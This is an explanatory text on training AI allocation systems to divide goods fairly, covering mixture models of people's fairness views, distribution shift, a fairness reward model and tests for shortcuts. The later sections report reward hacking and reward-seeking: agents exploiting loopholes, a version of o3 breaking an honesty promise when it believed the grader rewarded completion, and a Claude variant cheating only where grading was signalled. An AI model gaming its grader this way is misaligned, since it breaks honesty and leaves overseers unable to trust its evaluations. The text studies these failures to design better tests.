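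Some facts may predict people's choices well but not belong in a rule. Almost all the interviewees said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not affect who gets a kidney. They disagreed about criminal records. Some considered them relevant, while others thought using them would carry existing social bias into the decision. Several also hesitated over obesity because genes or poverty may cause it.

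A protected fact can still affect a model's allocations when it is left out of the inputs. If obesity or a criminal record is more common in one group, giving weight to either will affect that group more. To check for this, an auditor needs to know each patient's group, even though the allocator should not use that information.

People's choices may include considerations they would rather exclude. Some interviewees worried that being parents made them favour patients with children, and hoped that a computer could be more objective. A model trained on their choices would learn the same preference. Freedman and colleagues partly addressed this by first asking a separate group which facts should count. Because one interviewee changed their mind about working hours, it may be worth asking again after people have made some choices. A designer could also use a disputed fact only to break ties,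 as a few interviewees proposed.

### Keeping different views apart

Even with suitable facts, people will disagree about what is fair, and a model that fits one rule to everyone may learn a rule that nobody holds. If people held the three views in the proportions that Cappelen and colleagues estimated, their average preferred payout to the head player in the last round of the payout table would be 5.9 coins, which matches none of the three rules.

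The economists separated the views with a mixture model, which assumes that each person follows one of several principles, but that which one is unknown. For each principle, the program calculates how probable a person's whole series of choices would be if they followed it, and weights that probability by the share of the population that holds the principle. It then adjusts the shares and the other unknown quantities to make everyone's choices as probable as possible.

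Suppose a judge compares payouts for the head player in two of the rounds from the table. When everyone has given everything, the judge prefers 8.8 coins to 16, and when everyone has given 4, the judge prefers 3.0 to 6.4. Only effort-relative division is consistent with both choices. If people follow their principle 80% of the time, the probability of both answers is 0.16 if the judge believes in equal division, 0.64 for effort-relative division and 0.04 for contribution-proportional division. Starting from the estimated shares, the two answers raise the probability that this judge believes in effort-relative division from 38% to 76%.

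The method requires asking each person several different questions, because one answer per person is not enough to distinguish firm disagreement from wavering. Self-interest makes the task harder, so it would be easier with impartial judges. In Cappelen and colleagues' experiment, 75 of the 96 players offered less than any of the three ideals required, so the model could estimate how common each ideal was but could not classify individuals.

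A mixture model can also leave out views that people hold. When the economists removed contribution-proportional division from their model, the estimated share of believers in equal division rose from 43.5% to 51.3%. The model also fitted the choices much worse, a sign that a view was missing. Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026), in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, classified MBA students by three similar principles and found that 44.3% fitted none of them. A designer should therefore include a category for people who fit none of the known rules, and examine their answers before assuming they are noise.

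Once a system has estimated these views, someone still has to decide how to combine them into a single payout. In the round where the head player gives 5 coins, the payout would be 6.8 coins under equal division, 3.9 under effort-relative division and 8.0 under contribution-proportional division. If people prefer amounts closer to their own ideal, 6.8 would beat 3.9 by 62% to 38% and 8.0 by 82% to 18%. It would also beat the average of 5.9. But if the allocator always pays 6.8, the 38% who believe in effort-relative division never get the payout they prefer. Choosing a principle at random in proportion to its support would sometimes give them that payout, but would treat identical groups differently. Showing all three payouts with their support, as Dickerson and colleagues proposed for kidneys, would avoid this.

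## Whether learned fairness carries over to new situations

A program can do well in training for the wrong reason. Designers once rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite this case as a warning, and an allocator could go wrong in the same way. When Ana brings six of her twelve crates and Ben brings both of his, effort-relative division gives Ben 80 of the 120 euros. If the partner with the smaller crop is also the more generous one in every training example, a program can do well by favouring whoever has less. The mistake shows only after a distribution shift, when people use the system in situations that differ from those it trained on.

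### What can change

New people may hold different principles, as Americans and Norwegians do about inequality. New endowments can turn a majority into a minority. For example, the rule trained on votes was never applied to a group with three richer players and one poorer one. New rules of the game change how people can respond to a division, which matters a great deal if a rule was fair only because a player could stop contributing. New goods or domains raise new problems, such as how to share a cart, which, unlike coins, can't be divided in any chosen proportion.

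New wording changes none of these facts but may still change a language model's answer. The system's role may also change, for instance when a program that used to judge other people's divisions starts making its own. Finally, developers may optimise harder against the learned reward. The people and the task stay the same, but the system searches further for high scores and reaches allocations that nobody compared.

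The table shows which of these shifts researchers tested in each case.

| Case | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | Teachers became less reliable | Policies still balanced the parties' results |
| Voting game | New people | Learned rule won 54.5% to 66.2% of votes against the three principles |
| Common pool | New people, new rule for ending the game | Earnings rose over three games under the planner |
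| Network of pools | New networks, longer runs | Planner's results deteriorated on two of four network types |
| Bakery robot | Real teammates instead of a simulation | Predicted fairness 7 out of 7, actual rating 3.33 |
| Kidney choices | New pairs, same people | Best fine-tuned model predicted 77% of forced choices |
| Judging shares | New divisions | One model mostly copied the commonest answer, the other got worse |
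| Moral rewards in games | New payoff tables | Cooperation carried over, even where it left both players worse off |
| Utility function in games | Trust and ultimatum games | Agents often departed from the utility function |
| Written dilemmas | New dilemmas from the same collection | Large gain for one moral standpoint, none for another |

The two economic games provide the best evidence, because new people played under the learned rules. Most of the other tests differed less from training, because the new kidney pairs and pirate divisions were of the same kind as the training examples. In all of these cases, researchers did not train an allocator on one kind of good and test it on another. They also did not optimise against a learned reward at several strengths and ask people to judge each result.

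Wording can affect how models without any special training judge allocations. When Han and colleagues changed the setting of their pirate questions, Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of envy-free bundles fell from 75% to between 49% and 62%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted at least 98% of them in every setting. A developer who tested only Gemini might therefore miss the effect of the setting on other models.

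### A reward model for bias between groups

The most direct evidence on whether a reward model for fairness transfers to new situations is about discrimination, not the division of shares. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score language models' written reasoning and give low scores to steps that rely on stereotypes. They then used it on three tasks it had not been trained on.

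The training material came from BBQ, a collection of questions about social bias. Many of the questions give too little information to answer, and a model that relies on a stereotype will answer anyway. Hall and colleagues had four Llama models reason through 4,395 of these questions many times, which gave 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of the steps as biased and the rest as unbiased. To check the labels, three of the researchers each judged 100 steps. They agreed with one another 88% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 75%. The reward model, a small version of Llama, learned to predict the labels, so it is fitted to a language model's judgements and not to people's comparisons.

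To decide a new case, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The reward model gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and r is the average score of a chain. The answers then go to a vote in which each chain has a weight proportional to

exp(r / τ)

In one example about a criminal defendant, a chain that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.70 and a chain based on the defendant's record scored 0.93. With τ at 0.2, the second chain has about 3.2 times the weight of the first.

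Hall and colleagues measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. The table gives the reductions they report when Llama-3.2-3B did the reasoning.

| New task | Groups | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | African American and white defendants | 25% to 75% (false positives) |
| Moderating online comments | Religions, sexual orientations | up to 40% |
| Inferring occupation from a biography | Women and men | more than 20% |

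Accuracy did not fall significantly on any task, and on the comments it rose by about four percentage points. But the remaining gaps could still be large. For comments that mentioned religion, one measure of the gap started above 60 points, so even a 40% reduction would leave more than 36 points.

The reward model also worked, without retraining, on reasoning by Mistral-7B, which had not produced any of the training data. It reduced the gender gap in the biographies by roughly a third. On reoffending, it narrowed the overall gap in error rates but widened the gap in true positives compared with a simple majority vote. Hall and colleagues did change how they used the reward model, setting τ to 0.01 for Mistral instead of 0.2. At that setting, the chain scoring 0.93 outweighs the one scoring 0.70 by about ten billion to one, so the chain with the highest fairness score determines the answer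 almost by itself.

What the reward model learned is less clear. GPT-4o-mini sometimes labelled a step as biased merely because it named a group, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. It gave 0.744 to a chain that mentioned a racial stereotype but based its decision on other grounds, and 0.745 to a chain that based its decision on the stereotype. Group names can appear in the text of all three new tasks, so a filter that gave less weight to any chain naming a group might achieve part of the same improvement. Hall and colleagues did not test such a filter, but they did test a model trained on BBQ's own answer key, with one label per chain, and it worsened the racial gaps in predicting reoffending. Success on new tasks therefore depended on how they labelled the training data.

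Shares would be harder for a reward model to judge than stereotypes, because a single sentence often shows reliance on a stereotype, while the words "six crates" don't show whether six is half of what Ana had or all of it. The experiment shows that a fairness score can carry over to a new task when the signs of unfairness are much the same. It gives little reason to expect that of a score that depends on comparing several people's circumstances.

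### How a higher score can mean a worse division

In an invented example, Ana and Ben share nine crates that cannot be split. Observers compare only divisions in which all nine are handed out: 8 and 1, 7 and 2, 6 and 3, or 5 and 4. They care about how many crates the worse-off person gets, and between neighbouring divisions they choose the more even one three times out of four. The reward model's only input is the gap between the two shares. It fits these answers perfectly because, when all nine crates are handed out, the gap is always 9 minus twice the worse-off person's share. The fitted score falls by ln 3, about 1.1, for every two crates added to the gap.

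An allocator now trains on this score. Before training, it chooses each of the four divisions 24% of the time. The other 4% of the time, it gives Ana and Ben one crate each and leaves seven in the shed. This wasteful option has the highest score because it has no gap. The table shows what happens as developers weaken the penalty for departing from the original policy. Here τ is the strength of that penalty, not what it meant in the vote above.

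| Penalty τ | Average gap | Average for the worse-off person | Leaves seven crates in the shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.84 | 2.44 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.59 | 3.13 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 2.99 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.84 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 98% |

The gap shrinks in every row, so the learned score keeps rising. The worse-off person gains at first, as the allocator moves from 8 and 1 towards 5 and 4, but after that it mostly moves towards the shed. Developers who watched only the score would see steady progress. Raising a learned score past the point where it improves the real outcome is called overoptimisation. Enough comparisons of 5 and 4 with 1 and 1 would prevent it, but more comparisons between full divisions would not, just as equal endowments could not distinguish two payout rules.

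Language models do find such gaps when training allows it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games built with deliberate loopholes, one of them a flawed measure of success, and reports that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to.

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still mislead a policy. Ouyang and colleagues point out that comparisons usually involve two answers to the same question, so they do not determine how scores for different questions relate. In their experiments, a standard reward model scored helpfulness data and harmlessness data in noticeably different ranges.

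For a single division this hardly matters, because the allocator only chooses among ways to divide what is there. It could matter in a game like the common pool, where today's division affects tomorrow's pool. Suppose a fair division of a full pool scores 1 and an unfair one scores 0, while a fair division of a nearly empty pool scores 5 and an unfair one scores 4. Both rankings are right, but a planner that adds up scores over many rounds would get the highest total by running the pool down and keeping it low.

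Developers can keep the penalty strong, but the right strength depends on errors they don't yet know about. Collecting fresh judgements is a better safeguard. Balaguer and colleagues did this with new players after each training cycle of their voting game. For the nine crates, observers would likewise have to judge the allocator's actual choices before it had moved too far.

### Models that aim at the grader

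A large language model may also learn to work out what its grader (whatever scores its answers in training) rewards, and act on that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Two pieces of research from 2026 are relevant, though neither concerns allocation.

Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described the grader as rewarding task completion and company leaders as preferring honesty, and the other described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

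| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version was honest mainly when it had learned that honesty would score well. The trend also appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied.

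The effect may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes another limit. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It cheated on other graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model where there was no sign of grading. When the researchers told it that a grader would score its answers, it also did things it otherwise refused to do. If an allocator generalised like this, an obvious test would be a poor guide to how it behaves at work.

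The second study, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures responsible. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models, and they hope it will help developers find and remove the pressures that make misaligned traits spread.

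A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded actions only for their hidden quality, but gave some of them an extra trait that was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. In the crate example, leaving crates in the shed could become dominant only because the allocator already did it 4% of the time.

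### Why variety may help or hurt

Training on varied tasks works against narrow shortcuts. If developers divide 1,000 training steps equally among 20 tasks, a habit that earns reward in only one task is reinforced in 50 steps, while a strategy that earns reward in all of them is reinforced in 1,000. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent could learn to cooperate every time because cooperation was always rewarded in its training game. If training had also included a game in which joint defection gives the higher total payoff, the habit would have earned the agent less reward there.

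But the same arithmetic favours any strategy that works everywhere, which may include both a sound principle of division and a policy of guessing what the grader wants. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and in its toy model reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently diverse training even when it is very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues add that developers cannot remove reward-seeking simply by widening the training set. Training does not correct a model that correctly predicts its grader, because that model gets the same rewards as one that shares the developers' aims.

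How much a designer should worry depends on the system. The network in the voting game had no information about a grader, so more varied tasks would mainly have removed shortcuts. A large language model has read about graders and benchmarks, and it can often tell a training task from ordinary use. More varied tasks still remove shortcuts for such a model, but they may also leave the grader as the only thing the tasks have in common.

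Researchers at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on desirable behaviour into a wider reinforcement-learning run and found improvements on domains, tasks and grading methods that the training had not covered. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* lists fairness among the traits and reports gains on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health data alone also reduced deception and gaming of rewards in other areas. The benchmarks listed in the article cover honesty, flattery and health, among other things, but not the division of goods, so for designers of allocation systems the result is only a reason to try this kind of training.

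Explanations may be an easier way to influence what a model learns from its examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in which two identical models were trained on the same preferences about cheese. Before that, one was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, and the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. An allocator's developers could likewise explain that Ben gets 80 euros because he brought everything he had, not because his crop was small. The method has not yet been tested under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning.

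### A test that separates a principle from a shortcut

A decisive test would keep whole combinations of facts out of the training set, because a shortcut that works for every combination in training will also work on new examples of those combinations. The held-out combinations should be ones for which the shortcut and the principle give different answers.

In one example, a partner with a large crop and a partner with a small one divide either money or hours on a shared juice press. The question uses either "fair" or "acceptable" to describe the division, and either partner may contribute the larger fraction of their crop. Training uses six of the eight possible combinations.

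| They divide | Wording | Larger fraction came from | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | fair | small crop | training |
| Money | fair | large crop | test |
| Money | acceptable | small crop | training |
| Money | acceptable | large crop | training |
| Press hours | fair | small crop | training |
| Press hours | fair | large crop | training |
| Press hours | acceptable | small crop | test |
| Press hours | acceptable | large crop | training |

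The model has still seen every pair of these facts together in training. But whenever it had to divide money fairly, the partner with the smaller crop had been the more generous. Suppose Ana now brings all twelve of her crates and Ben brings one of his two. Effort-relative division gives Ana 80 euros and Ben 40. A model that had learned to give two thirds of the money to the smaller grower would give Ana 40 and Ben 80.

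People also have to judge the test combinations, because they may apply a different principle to press hours than to money. Half of these judges should have supplied training answers and half should be new. If the model predicts only the new judges' answers badly, the likely cause is the change in people, but if it predicts both groups' answers badly, the likely cause is the combination being tested.

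The researchers should then compare the model with written rules on the same test cases: the three payout formulas, the suspected shortcut, and always giving the most common training answer. Comparison with that last rule would reveal a collapse like the one in the pirate study. If one of the formulas predicts people's answers as well as the model does, designers have little reason to use the model, since they can read and check the formula.

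Han and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for cases with and without a human consensus, since an overall figure can hide the difference. Suppose 95% of people agree on each of 80 easy cases and 60% agree on each of 20 contested ones. A model that always picks the majority answer matches 88% of all answers. A model that picks the majority answer on the easy cases but guesses between two possible answers on the contested ones still matches 86%, although it has learned nothing about the contested cases.

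The better measure for those cases is how closely the model's predicted percentages match the split among people. Measuring that split takes many more judges per case than the four or so in the pirate study. If opinion is evenly divided, the majority among 100 judges will rarely exceed 60%.

To test the effects of optimisation, developers could train policies against the learned reward with progressively weaker penalties and ask new people to compare each policy's allocations with the previous policy's. With the nine crates, observers would begin to prefer the earlier policy somewhere between τ = 1 and τ = 0.5, while the score was still rising. To test a language model for reward-seeking, developers could give it identical division tasks with and without a notice that a grader will score the answer, and check that the shares stay the same.
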